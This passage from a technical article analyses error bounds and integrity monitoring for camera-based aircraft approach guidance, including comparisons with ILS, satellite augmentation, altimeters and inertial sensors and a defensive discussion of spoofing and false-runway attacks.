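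Almost none of this comes from noise. The near end of the runway is about 184 pixels wide in the image, and with all four corners good, it fixes the distance to within a standard deviation of about 15 m. If one near corner may be wrong, the solver has to fall back on the far end, which is 5 km away and only 74 pixels wide. The standard deviation rises to about 96 m, so the steepest slope is about 95 m per unit of residual:

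$$7.0 \times 95 + 4.56 \times 15 \approx 730 \text{ m}$$

A figure this large is only approximate. The derivation assumes that pixels move in proportion to changes in pose, and that assumption fails when the error is a third of the distance.

The paper gives 24 to 52 m for the sideways and vertical bounds, and by the formula, the smaller figure is the sideways bound. The bounds shrink greatly if another sensor supplies the orientation. Seen from almost straight ahead, the corners shift in nearly the same way when the aircraft moves along the approach as when its pitch changes, so knowing the pitch removes much of the ambiguity.

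For comparison, Coordinates, a navigation magazine, gives alert limits of 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach down to 200 feet. According to EGNOS, the European satellite-based augmentation system, its service meets the International Civil Aviation Organization's Category I requirements.

| Bound at 2 km | Orientation estimated from the image | Orientation supplied | Alert limit |
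|---|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | Over 700 m | Under 140 m | 40 m |
| Sideways | About 24 m | About 2.5 m | 40 m |
| Vertical | About 52 m | About 6 m | 35 m |

When the orientation is estimated from the image, the undetected error with four corners can exceed both the vertical and horizontal limits. When the orientation is supplied, only the error in distance along the runway can exceed its limit. That failure is less serious than it looks, because on a 3-degree path a distance error of 140 m changes the intended height by about 7 m. The formula also works for any linear combination of pose components, so a designer can bound the deviation from the glide path directly, at about 2 m in this example.

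These tighter figures treat the supplied orientation as exact. If the inertial unit or a slightly bent camera mount makes the heading wrong by 0.05 degrees, the solver places the aircraft about 2 m to one side, which is most of the 2.5 m bound. The same error adds about 26 to T, against a threshold of about 31, so it would also cause frequent false alarms. A designer needs to include the orientation error in the noise model before using the position-only bounds.

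Using more keypoints also lowers the bound. In a separate test 1 km from the threshold and 150 m above it, with the orientation estimated from the image, Bruvik and colleagues added points along the runway edges. The bound on the distance error fell from over 400 m with four points to roughly 32 m with 20 and under 26 m with 30. Beyond a few points, the noise term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the fault term to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of points. Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the bound.

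Like the residual test, the improvement depends on the points having independent errors, because averaging does not remove an error they all share. Nobody has yet published these bounds for real runway images, and the paper leaves that to future work.

### How much risk to allow

The budget of 1 in 100,000 is illustrative and looser than an approach would need. Thys and colleagues derive theirs from the permitted rate of aircraft losses, 1 in 100 million approaches, and assume about ten incidents for every catastrophic accident. They assign half of the resulting risk to integrity, then multiply by seven because crews recover from some misleading guidance, which gives an integrity limit of 3.5 in 10 million. Of this, 2 in 10 million covers errors that originate outside the aircraft and that the onboard monitor has to catch, including misread runway features.

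For the camera, Thys and colleagues divide the 2 × 10⁻⁷ between extreme noise and biased landmarks. They give 4 × 10⁻⁸ to noise. The article prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for biased landmarks, but the two figures would then leave nearly three quarters of the budget unused. The intended figure is probably 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the sum correct. With their assumed failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, the monitor may miss at most

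$$P_{MD} = \frac{1.6\times10^{-7}}{1.6\times10^{-4}} = 10^{-3}$$

or one failure in a thousand. The printed figure would make it one in 10,000. For the four-corner test, this changes λ̄ only from about 7.8 to 8.5, so the misprint matters little to the size of the bound. It matters more to anyone who has to demonstrate the missed-detection rate by testing, since ten times as many failures would be needed.

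Using the whole 2 × 10⁻⁷ in Bruvik and colleagues' formula raises the 730 m bound to about 870 m. Although the permitted risk is 50 times smaller, the bound grows by only a fifth because the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off so quickly. The result therefore depends heavily on the errors being Gaussian far beyond the range anyone has measured.

The two budgets also use different units. Bruvik and colleagues calculate theirs for one image, while Thys and colleagues calculate theirs for a whole approach and assume that a vision failure, once it occurs, lasts until the approach ends. An engineer who combines the methods has to decide how many independent chances of failure an approach contains.

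The bound also depends on how many false alarms are allowed, since allowing fewer requires a higher threshold, which lets larger faults through. Thys and colleagues can use a fairly low threshold because they allow false alarms to interrupt the camera on about 3% of approaches. That rate is tolerable because guidance stops only if GNSS is also unavailable. A threshold of 23, which gives false alarms on about 2.4% of approaches under the earlier assumptions, would be acceptable in their design, but not in one where the camera was the only source of guidance.

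### Keypoint fault rates

Both calculations depend on a fault rate that nobody has measured. Satellite operators can estimate their fault rate from decades of monitoring data, but Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a rate of 1 in 10,000. Thys and colleagues took a rate of the same size from an earlier study and raised it slightly.

The tighter budget leaves little room for this assumption to be wrong. Four corners make six possible pairs, so the chance of two simultaneous faults is about 6p². If p is 1 in 10,000, this uses 30% of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ budget. At about 1.8 in 10,000, it uses the whole budget, and the method can no longer give a finite bound. With the looser budget, this happens at about 1.3 in 1,000.

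To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, a network must process about 30,000 independent test images without a fault. Successive video frames are not independent, so the images would have to come from many runways, seasons and times of day. The result would apply only to the network tested, because retraining could change the rate.

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, but an edge has a corner at each end, so this fault would usually displace two corners. The 184 m error that Valentin and colleagues found also involved two corners, both at the far end. If a single cause misplaces two corners once in 100,000 images, it uses up the looser budget. Glare, standing water and worn paint could plausibly do this.

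A designer can group keypoints by what might go wrong with them. One fault hypothesis could cover every point on the left edge, another every threshold marking and a third every light. The slope formula still works as long as the remaining points determine the pose. Points along a single straight edge do not, because the camera could rotate around that line without changing where those points appear in the image. Points elsewhere on the runway, or an orientation from the inertial unit, would resolve the ambiguity.

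### The bound under attack

An attacker who can shift only one corner gains nothing by choosing the direction carefully, because the bound already covers the worst direction. However, the attack makes it more likely that the error exceeds the bound without an alarm. The method allows the test to miss 1 fault in 80 on the assumption that faults are rare, but on an attacked image the fault is certain. The probability of an undetected error larger than the bound could therefore rise from 1 in 100,000 to as much as about 1 in 80.

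Correcting this increases the bound only modestly. If the designer treats the one-corner fault as certain, the test may miss only five in a million such faults, so λ̄ rises from 7.0 to about 9.2 and the bound rises from 730 m to about 940 m. The designer then does not have to estimate how likely an attack of limited reach is.

The number of corners an attacker can move is much harder to deal with. When a full pose is estimated from four corners, moving two of them in a coordinated way is enough to remove the guarantee. Extra keypoints allow the method to monitor pairs, and Bruvik and colleagues found that the penalty for doing so shrinks as keypoints are added. But an attacker who alters the scene so that one runway edge appears in the wrong place moves every keypoint on that edge, perhaps half of a set of 30. Monitoring pairs does not help in that case, though testing the hypothesis that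 the whole edge is wrong would.

If all the keypoints move to match a different pose, they leave no residual, so the protection level calculation cannot detect the error. With a false runway of the correct dimensions 200 m to one side of the real one, the calculation could report a sideways protection level of 2.5 m. That bound would hold relative to the false runway, but the aircraft's estimated position relative to the real runway would be wrong by 200 m.

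An attack can also change the uncertainties that the network reports. Inflating them weakens the residual test, as described earlier, but it also raises the protection level in the same proportion. The aircraft stops using the camera once the protection level passes the alert limit. This check partly makes up for the weaker residual test, but it also lets an attacker make the camera unavailable. Understated uncertainties are more dangerous when the keypoints have moved consistently. Halving the uncertainties halves the protection level, and although smaller uncertainties amplify any mismatch in the residual test, keypoints that moved consistently produce no mismatch.

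The bound holds against an attacker who can corrupt at most one of the listed groups of keypoints, if the designer treats that corruption as certain and the uncertainties of the untouched keypoints are accurate. It does not hold against an attacker who can replace the whole runway in the image, even if the calculated bound is small.

### Other ways to bound the error

Solution separation, another method from satellite navigation, calculates the position once with all the measurements and again with each suspect group left out, and raises an alarm if the positions differ too much. A designer can set separate tolerances for sideways and vertical errors, whereas T combines every mismatch into one number. The method still needs a list of faults, and the position without a near corner is as imprecise as before, so it would not solve the problem in the four-corner case.

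Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with measured errors. Engineers run the network on a set of labelled images and enlarge its predicted regions until they contain the true answer in a chosen proportion of cases. The same proportion then holds for new images, but only if they come from the same population as the labelled ones, and an attacker's images do not. The method is also poorly suited to very small risks, because a standard conformal bound that fails twice in 10 million cases needs about 5 million labelled images. Published work on runway detection has permitted a failure rate of 30%.

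The reachability method of Santa Cruz and Shoukry needs no fault rate, because its bound follows from camera geometry. Their experiment used a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long, and 1,320 images from an event camera. They kept the sideways position fixed and divided a small range of heights, distances and pitch angles into 27 regions. Preparing the filters took about 20 minutes per region, or nine hours in total. In the two examples they report in detail, the method chose the correct region and the error stayed within the bound. A real approach would involve sideways movement and far more regions. The method is no stronger than a protection level against a convincing false runway.

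According to the survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, the biggest obstacle to using camera positioning in safety-critical applications is the lack of a mature framework for integrity monitoring. Some researchers have responded by monitoring cameras and satellites together. In vision-aided RAIM, which Bruvik and colleagues trace to work by Fu and colleagues in 2015, visual landmarks act as additional satellites in the receiver's consistency test. A spoofer can shift all the satellite measurements so that they agree on a false position, but cannot move the landmarks by radio, so a large enough shift will still make the satellite measurements disagree with the landmarks.

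## Comparing the camera with landing radio signals, satellite navigation and altimeters

A position from another source can expose a false runway that passes the residual test. If the network picks a parallel runway 200 m to one side, the camera's position will differ from a GNSS receiver's by about 200 m. Smaller displacements are harder to catch because the check has to tolerate the normal differences between two working instruments.

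### What each reference can check

The table assumes a 3 km runway, a 3-degree approach and a localizer (the ILS transmitter for sideways guidance) 300 m beyond the far end. Distances are from the threshold.

| Reference | What it measures | Accuracy | What it can check | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILS localizer | Angle left or right of the centreline | Category I: 53 m at 6 km, 13 m at 1 km, 11 m at 300 m. Category III: 48 m, 4.5 m, 3.8 m | Sideways position | False signals, jamming, reflections |
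| ILS glide slope | Angle above or below the approach path | Category I: 16 m at 6 km, 3.3 m at 1 km, 1.5 m at 300 m. Category III: 15 m, 2.2 m, 1.0 m | Height, if the distance is known | False signals, jamming, reflections |
| GNSS with SBAS | Position in three dimensions | Typically 1 to 2 m at any distance | Sideways position, height and distance | Jamming, false satellite signals, false corrections |
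| GNSS with GBAS | Position in three dimensions | Typically about 1 m near the airport | Sideways position, height and distance | Jamming, false satellite signals, false corrections or path data |
| Radio altimeter | Height above the ground directly below | About 1 m near the ground, a few per cent of height higher up | Height, over known terrain | Interference, false echoes, unexpected terrain |
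| Barometric altimeter | Air pressure, converted to altitude | 8 m for each hectopascal of error in the pressure setting, plus a temperature error | Height | Wrong pressure setting, blocked pressure port |
| Weather radar | Direction and distance of strong echoes | A 3-degree beam is 310 m wide at 6 km and 50 m wide at 1 km | Gross errors only | Jamming, false echoes |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Direction and distance in finer detail | Depends on the unit | Distance, and sideways position if the runway edges show up | Jamming, false echoes |

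None of these references measures the camera's orientation, which the system has to check against the inertial unit.

The localizer's antennas broadcast two tones, one stronger to the left of the centreline and the other to the right. The aircraft's receiver compares their strengths and shows the aircraft's angle from the centreline as a needle deflection. ICAO's *Annex 10*, the international standard for these signals, sets the sensitivity so that the needle reaches full scale about 107 m from the centreline at the threshold. Farther out, the same deflection means the aircraft is farther from the centreline. The glide slope works similarly in the vertical plane, and its needle reaches full scale about 0.7 degrees above or below the path.

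The ILS figures in the table are the standard's 95% limits on bends in the signal, converted from angles to metres. The standard also allows the whole beam to be misaligned by up to about 10 m at the threshold for Category I and 3 m for Category III, the class for landing in the lowest visibility. These limits come from the 1999–2001 text of the standard. eCFR's *§ 171.47 Performance requirements* still refers to Annex 10 for US installations that the federal government does not run. Many installations do better than the limits, but a designer can't assume that without measurements from the runway in question.

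A monitor on the ground must act if the airport's beam moves too far. ICAO allows a Category I localizer to stay outside its limits for up to 10 seconds and a Category III localizer for up to 2 seconds. An airliner flies about 720 m in 10 seconds. The monitor checks only the airport's own transmission, so it offers little protection against a false signal from elsewhere. Aircraft and vehicles on the ground can also disturb a genuine beam. Klushyn and colleagues note that controllers may have to keep areas near the antennas clear during automatic landings.

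Before comparing two positions, the software has to convert them to the same moment and the same point on the aircraft. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* describes a filter that allows for image-processing delay. At 72 metres a second, an uncorrected delay of 0.2 seconds puts the camera's position 14 m too far back, but only 0.8 m too high. Similarly, if the GNSS antenna is 20 m behind the camera and the aircraft is pointing 10 degrees into a crosswind, the two are 3.5 m apart sideways relative to the direction of travel.

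### Setting the threshold

If the camera and the reference have independent errors, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The alarm threshold is a multiple of the resulting standard deviation:

$$D = k\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{camera}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reference}}^2}$$

The multiplier k sets the false-alarm rate. For Gaussian errors, a rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons requires k ≈ 4.42. At that rate, one comparison a second over the camera's 80-second working range would cause a false alarm on at most 0.08% of approaches. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches described earlier, k would have to be about 4.85, which would make every threshold 10% larger.

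An error exactly as large as the threshold raises an alarm only half the time, because noise can push the measured difference either way. To catch an error reliably, the check needs a further margin:

$$E = (k + m)\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{camera}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reference}}^2}$$

Here m ≈ 3.09 for a missed-detection rate of 1 in 1,000, the rate derived earlier from Thys and colleagues' budget.

In the earlier example, the aircraft is 1 km before the threshold and the camera places it 10 m to one side of its true position. The long-lens camera's pixel noise contributes only about 0.1 m of sideways error if the inertial unit supplies the orientation. A heading uncertainty of 0.05 degrees contributes about 1 m, so the camera's σ is about 1 m.

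The ILS comparison needs the displacement as a fraction of full scale. With the localizer a distance L from the threshold and the aircraft a distance d before it, a displacement y gives

$$F = \frac{y}{107\text{ m}} \times \frac{L}{L+d} = \frac{10}{107} \times \frac{3300}{4300} \approx 0.07$$

The error therefore moves the needle by only 7% of full scale. For a Category I localizer, the permitted bends correspond to a standard deviation of 6.9 m at this distance. Treating the alignment limit as three standard deviations gives a further 4.5 m, and the root sum of squares of the two is 8.2 m. The same method gives 2.6 m for Category III. Neither total includes errors in the aircraft's receiver.

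The assumed standard deviations are 1 m for the SBAS position and 0.5 m for the runway survey. Errors in the survey also affect any comparison between the camera and GNSS.

| Reference at 1 km | Standard deviation of the difference | Alarm threshold | Smallest error caught 99.9% of the time | Chance of catching a 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILS, Category I limits | 8.3 m | 37 m (26% of full scale) | 62 m | Under 0.1% |
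| ILS, Category III limits | 2.8 m | 12 m (9% of full scale) | 21 m | 19% |
| SBAS | 1.5 m | 6.6 m | 11 m | 99% |

SBAS is a much better reference than ILS for small sideways errors. Even with Category I limits, the ILS comparison still catches the large errors that the residual test misses, such as mistaking a parallel runway 200 m away for the correct one. Averaging repeated ILS comparisons has limited benefit because it does not remove the error from a misaligned localizer, which persists throughout the approach. An airline could measure the offset at each runway and subtract it, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever the airport adjusted the equipment.

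The 6.6 m threshold depends on the assumed SBAS accuracy, which is not guaranteed on any particular approach. *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing*, by Walter, Wang and Blanch, uses a more cautious rule for comparing two satellite positions, raising an alarm only if the positions differ by more than the sum of their protection levels. In areas of good SBAS coverage, the horizontal protection level is below 40 m. If it were close to 40 m and the camera's were 2.5 m, the threshold would be over 42 m, and a 10 m displacement would not raise an alarm. A designer can use the tighter threshold to warn the crew and the looser one to reject a source automatically.

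SBAS can also check the distance to the runway, which ILS deviations do not give. When the orientation is estimated from the image, pixel noise alone makes the long-lens camera's distance estimate uncertain by about 4 m at 1 km, which gives a threshold of roughly 18 m. In the taxiway example, the wide-angle camera placed the aircraft a kilometre too far back, so any working GNSS receiver would have revealed the error.

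### Height and the ground before the runway

On a 3-degree approach, an aircraft 1 km before the threshold is 68 m above the runway. If it is over a valley 15 m lower than the runway, its radio altimeter correctly shows 83 m. The software therefore needs a terrain profile of the approach before it can compare this reading with the height estimated from the camera.

It also needs the aircraft's position along the profile. On ground with a 5% slope, a distance error of 100 m changes the expected reading by 5 m. Trees, buildings and parked vehicles cause further differences. At runways used for low-visibility landings, airports try to keep the last 300 m before the threshold nearly level so that altimeters give smooth readings, but this helps only in the last few seconds.

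Suppose the standard deviations are 2% of height for the altimeter, 2 m for the terrain profile and 1 m for the camera's height estimate. At 1 km from the runway, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 m and the check's threshold is about 12 m. The check could expose a false runway that made the aircraft appear 20 m too high, but not the 10 m sideways error, because the ground 10 m to one side is usually at almost the same height.

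Combining the two sources in a filter does not provide this check. Kartikeyan and Steck (2026), in *Vision Based Navigation System For An Aircraft in Approach Phase*, fused camera positions with simulated inertial and radio-altimeter data in a flight simulator. The filter rejected spurious peaks and bridged gaps in the camera data, but its altitude closely followed the radio altimeter's, so if the altimeter were wrong, the filter's altitude would probably be wrong too.

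Radio altimeters also face interference from high-powered wireless services, which the United States is allowing into a neighbouring band. Today's altimeters cannot withstand these signals. According to the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), the interference can produce a wrong height or no height. Automatic landing systems use the altimeter to help determine when to raise the nose and reduce power, so a wrong reading near the ground can be catastrophic.

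The rule, signed on 24 July 2026, applies in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia and requires radio altimeters to tolerate these signals. US airlines and larger foreign airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, one day before the new services may start. Other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. In a band already in use, 21 wireless companies have voluntarily limited their signals, but that commitment ends on 1 January 2028.

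The interference tolerance required of altimeters covers normal transmissions in neighbouring bands, not a deliberate false echo in the altimeter's own band. The FAA notes that most airliners carry two or three altimeters. Comparing their readings exposes a failed unit, but interference may affect all of them in the same way.

A barometric altimeter doesn't have this weakness, but it is less precise. An error of one hectopascal in the pressure setting changes the indicated altitude by about 8 m. Air temperature adds an error of roughly 4% of the height above the airport for every 10 degrees Celsius away from the standard temperature. For a 10-degree difference, this is nearly 3 m at 1 km from the runway and about 13 m at 6 km. The altimeter can still catch large errors, such as the one in the taxiway example, where the solver's height was 120 m too high.

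Crews set the altimeter using a pressure value that they usually receive by radio, so an attacker may be able to make it show the wrong altitude. Gerhard Berz of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, described a case of false radio instructions in Inside GNSS around 2018. Someone near a major European airport posed as a controller and spoke to aircraft on final approach, and it took several weeks to find him. In the meantime, the airport assigned only female controllers to that approach and told pilots to ignore male voices. An impostor could also give crews a false pressure setting, although they can compare it with the airport's recorded weather broadcast.

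Radar could supply the distance, which the camera measures poorly. Veneruso studied combining a camera with a radar for air taxis, which may land where ILS is unavailable and buildings obstruct satellite signals. An ordinary weather radar's beam is wider than a runway through most of the approach, so the radar can do little more than confirm that an airport lies ahead. Millimetre-wave radar could do better, because smooth pavement reflects less energy back to the aircraft than grass does. But few airliners carry millimetre-wave radar, and a designer would need measurements from many runways before setting a threshold.

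### When the landing beam is false

A camera can also check the ILS. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) tested false ILS signals on a real receiver. They also simulated the effect of these signals on landings using the X-Plane flight simulator's automatic landing function, with five landings for each setting. The attacker could alter the ILS signals but not the camera's view or GNSS.

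| False localizer offset | Average touchdown distance from the centreline |
|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | About 18 m |
| 1.0 degrees | About 35 m |
| 1.5 degrees | About 52 m |

The readings did not change abruptly during the simulated attacks. The researchers did not test a real aircraft or include a camera-based check.

The touchdown positions suggest that the localizer was about 2 km beyond the touchdown point. If so, a 0.5-degree offset would put the aircraft about 29 m from the centreline at 1 km before the runway threshold. A camera check with Category III limits would alert at about 13 m there and should catch all three offsets. With Category I limits, it would alert at about 38 m, so it would catch the two larger offsets but probably miss the smallest. Checking closer to the runway would hardly help, because the false offset and the ILS tolerance are both angles, so the corresponding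 distances shrink together. Comparing the camera with SBAS as well would help the crew decide whether the camera or the ILS was wrong.

These estimates assume that the camera can see the runway. Sathaye and colleagues consider the attack most dangerous in Category III conditions, when the decision height can be as low as 15 m and there may be no time to go around. A visible-light camera may see nothing in such weather. Thys and colleagues assume that weather prevents camera measurements on one approach in 20. In Category I conditions, the crew must see the runway by a height of 61 m and could then notice that they were well to one side of it.

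The vertical result is harder to interpret. When Sathaye and colleagues set the false glide path to 2.9 degrees instead of 3, the simulated aircraft landed almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone. But a change of 0.1 degrees moves the path by only about 2 m at 1 km before the threshold, so the overshoot was probably due in large part to how the simulator's autopilot handled the last part of the landing. ICAO allows a genuine 3-degree glide path to be wrong by 0.12 degrees even for Category III, so a camera check could not flag such a small shift without also rejecting many genuine glide paths.

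### False satellite corrections

Receivers completely trust the corrections in SBAS messages and the uncertainty figures that come with them. An attacker who can make a receiver accept false messages can therefore move the calculated position while keeping the protection level small. Walter and colleagues calculated how far the position could be moved, assuming that the GPS signals were genuine.

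The message format limits the error that false SBAS messages can add to the measured distance to one satellite to about 650 m for the older single-frequency service and 250 m for the newer dual-frequency one. The false messages also control which satellites the receiver uses and how much weight each gets, so an attacker can choose a combination that magnifies the error. In a 24-hour simulation with users around North America, the magnification was roughly 10 to 50 times for the older service and 5 to 25 times for the newer one. The position could be wrong by up to 32 km with the older service and 6 km with the newer one. These are calculated worst cases, and the researchers did not attack a receiver.

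During an approach, a much smaller error would be more useful to an attacker. False corrections can shift the position by a constant amount without changing the velocity or acceleration that the receiver derives from GPS, so comparing these with the inertial unit's values would not reveal the shift. The camera measures position, so comparing its position with the SBAS position can reveal a constant shift if the shift is large enough.

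Walter and colleagues propose two limits that need no camera. The first one uses the fact that GPS rarely makes large errors. Between 2008 and 2025, GPS had nine satellite faults and never two at once. A receiver should therefore be suspicious if SBAS sends large corrections for several GPS satellites. It subtracts the median correction from each one and compares the result with a limit:

$$|\Delta y_j - \text{median}(\Delta y)| > 4.42\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{URA},j}^2 + \sigma_{\text{UDRE},j}^2}$$

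Here Δy is the correction for satellite j, σ_URA is the uncertainty GPS broadcasts for that satellite, and σ_UDRE is the uncertainty SBAS gives for its correction. If two or more satellites exceed the limit, the receiver stops using that SBAS signal. It also drops any single satellite that exceeds the limit and has a correction of more than 30 m. On the days Walter and colleagues examined, the second-largest correction from each real SBAS service stayed below half the limit, so false alarms should be rare. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* adds that receiver makers could use a multiplier well below 4.42.

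The second limit applies to the difference between the SBAS position and one that the receiver calculates without SBAS, using RAIM or its newer dual-frequency version, ARAIM. This limit is the sum of the two positions' protection levels.

| Check | Approximate error that can remain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on corrections | 300 to 1,500 m for the older service, 150 to 750 m for the newer | Does not cover ionospheric corrections, Galileo corrections or distances measured to the SBAS satellites |
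| Comparison with single-frequency RAIM | 300 m horizontally, 1 km vertically | Needs genuine GPS signals |
| Comparison with dual-frequency ARAIM | 80 m horizontally, 150 m vertically | Needs genuine GPS and Galileo signals |
| Comparison with the camera at 1 km | 11 m sideways | Needs a clear view of the genuine runway |

A software update should be enough to add the first limit to existing receivers, and both limits would greatly reduce the worst-case error. But even an 80 m sideways error is more than the width of the runway, so neither limit is enough to protect a landing. The camera comparison allows much less error, provided that its threshold doesn't grow with the uncertainty that SBAS reports, which an attacker could increase with the false messages. The designer should keep the threshold constant, or stop using SBAS when its reported uncertainty exceeds a set limit.

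### Authentication

Authentication would prevent an attacker from forging SBAS corrections by letting a receiver confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. SBAS providers are developing a cryptographic method that works alongside existing signals, but Walter and colleagues expect the standards to take several more years and installation to take longer.

GBAS already has a form of authentication, which protects both the corrections and the approach path that the airport station broadcasts to aircraft. Berz reported in Inside GNSS that the scheme was mandatory for Category II and III operations and recommended for Category I, and expected it to make spoofing very difficult. However, the 2026 article in Inside GNSS describes the protocol as simple and limited to indicating which message slots should contain a given station's data. That is weaker than a digital signature, so a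 safety case should not treat GBAS messages as cryptographically secure.

Galileo, the European satellite system, began offering authenticated navigation messages on its open service in July 2025. Most airliner receivers use only GPS and SBAS, so they cannot check these messages. Neither ILS signals nor radio altimeter echoes are authenticated.

Authenticating messages would not be enough to prevent attacks, because a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive as well as from what they contain. Sathaye and colleagues point out that an attacker could relay genuine GPS signals with altered delays, and that recorded ILS signals would still work even if they were signed. Berz ranked protecting navigation data third, after protecting the approach path and the distance measurements.

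An approach also leaves little time for authentication. A Category I system must warn of a dangerous error within 6 seconds, so the receiver would have to collect and verify a signature faster than that, leaving some time for reception errors. A longer signature is harder to forge but takes longer to receive, and a brief interruption can spoil it. Berz suggested authenticating once or twice before the approach begins and relying on other monitors after that. He also thought automatically comparing GNSS height with barometric altitude might be a simpler improvement.

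## Comparing camera motion with inertial sensors and flight dynamics

An inertial unit needs no outside signal, so a false runway, satellite signal or ILS beam does not change its readings. But the unit measures only changes, so its starting position and velocity have to come from another source, and errors in them persist or grow.

### How quickly inertial position drifts

Over the minute or so in which the camera is useful, the inertial position error in any one direction is roughly

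$$\delta p(t) \approx \delta p_0 + \delta v_0\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta a\,t^2$$

Here δp₀ and δv₀ are the errors in the starting position and velocity, and δa is a constant error in the measured acceleration. The table shows how much typical errors add.

| Source of error | Added after 30 s | Added after 80 s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting velocity wrong by 0.1 m/s | 3 m | 8 m |
| Tilt wrong by 0.01 degrees | 0.8 m | 5.5 m |
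| Accelerometer bias of 0.00001 g (high-grade unit) | 0.04 m | 0.3 m |
| Accelerometer bias of 0.001 g (low-cost unit) | 4.4 m | 31 m |

A tilt error makes the inertial unit register a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. With a good unit, errors in the starting velocity and tilt cause far more drift than accelerometer errors do. These starting values usually depend on GNSS corrections earlier in the flight, so a spoofer may already have corrupted them.

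### The innovation monitor

For each frame, the filter uses the inertial readings to move its last estimate forward to the time of the new image. It then calculates the innovation, γ, and how large the innovation should normally be, S:

$$\gamma_k = z_k - H\bar{x}_k \qquad\qquad S_k = HP_kH^{\top} + V_k$$

Here z is the pose from the camera, x̄ is the predicted state and H selects the parts of the state that the camera measures. P is the uncertainty of the prediction and V is that of the camera, which the software can calculate from the pixel uncertainties of a network like the one that Valentin and colleagues trained. The monitor divides each squared innovation by its expected size and adds up the results over N frames:

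$$q_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \gamma_k^{\top} S_k^{-1} \gamma_k$$

As in the residual test, the alarm threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution, on the assumption that the errors are independent and Gaussian. Here the distribution has N times as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements per frame.

Summing squared innovations is a poor way to detect a small, steady error. Suppose an attack adds 0.3 standard deviations to every sideways innovation for 20 seconds, or 600 frames. A single-frame test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises an alarm only above 4.42 standard deviations, so it will very probably miss the attack. The sum of squares over all 600 frames rises from 600 to 654 on average, but its threshold at the same false-alarm rate is about 759.

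Adding the innovations with their signs works much better. The attack adds 180 to a sum whose normal standard deviation is about 24.5, a shift of more than 7 standard deviations. Squaring first discards the direction of the error, which is the best evidence of a steady push to one side. Errors that alternate in direction cancel in the signed sum, so a designer can run both tests. Camera errors that persist from frame to frame make both tests less sensitive than calculated here.

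Both tests lose sensitivity if the camera also corrects the inertial prediction, because the filter then gradually absorbs a false drift. The software can avoid this by running a second inertial solution that the camera does not correct, and periodically restarting that solution from a trusted position and velocity.

### A jump, a drift and a constant offset

Take an aircraft flying at 70 m/s with a camera that records 30 frames a second. The aircraft moves 2.3 m forward between frames.

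Sudden jumps in estimated position or rotation are easy to catch. If the position estimated from the camera moves 10 m sideways between two frames, the implied sideways speed is 300 m/s. With the camera uncertainty of about 1 m used in the previous section, the innovation is about 10 standard deviations, so the filter rejects the frame. The uniform pixel shift described earlier, which imitates a 0.6-degree turn, implies a turn rate of 18 degrees a second if it appears within one frame, and the gyroscopes would measure no such turn.

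Rejecting individual frames is not enough if the false position persists, because the filter's uncertainty grows while it ignores the camera, and it then accepts larger differences between the measured and predicted positions. If its velocity is uncertain by 0.1 m/s, it would accept the 10 m displacement after about 20 seconds. The software should record the jump and exclude the camera until an independent source confirms the position it reports.

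If an attack makes the camera's position estimate drift sideways at 0.5 m/s, the estimate is off by 10 m after 20 seconds. It moves less than 2 cm per frame, and a real aircraft would drift at the same speed if its track changed by only 0.4 degrees. No limit on plausible aircraft motion can catch this, so detection depends on how accurately the inertial unit estimates sideways velocity.

With a velocity uncertainty of 0.1 m/s, the false drift is 5 standard deviations, and a check with a threshold of 4.42 standard deviations detects it about 70% of the time. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the false displacement and the inertial error grow at the same rate. Adding a heading uncertainty of 0.05 degrees lowers the detection rate to about 44%. The heading error shifts the camera's estimate by an amount that shrinks as the runway gets closer, which looks like a sideways drift of 0.06 m/s.

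The following table uses the same threshold but ignores the camera's noise and heading error.

| Inertial velocity uncertainty | Slowest drift caught 99.9% of the time | False displacement after 20 s at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 0.03 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 4.5 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 15 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 45 m |

Comparing camera motion with inertial measurements cannot reveal a constant position offset. Suppose a false runway is already 10 m to one side of the real one when the network first detects it. The position estimated from the camera is then 10 m off throughout the approach, but the estimated velocity is correct, so it matches the inertial measurements however long the monitor runs. Detecting the error requires an absolute reference, such as the GNSS and ILS comparisons in the previous section or a match with the surrounding scene.

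The residual test misses scale errors, but the inertial unit can expose them. If the runway dimensions on record are 10% too large, the camera's distances are too, and the aircraft appears to approach at 77 m/s instead of 70. In the earlier taxiway example, the wide-angle camera placed the aircraft about twice as far away as it was, so the apparent approach speed would also be about double.

Researchers have had little suitable data for testing such monitors. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing runway datasets, including both versions of LARD, consist mainly of separate images without matching inertial measurements. They built a simulator that produces continuous stereo video, inertial readings and the true position relative to the runway, with sensor errors the user can control. The simulator supplies data for developing integrity monitors but does not include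 one.

### Inertial checks on false satellite signals

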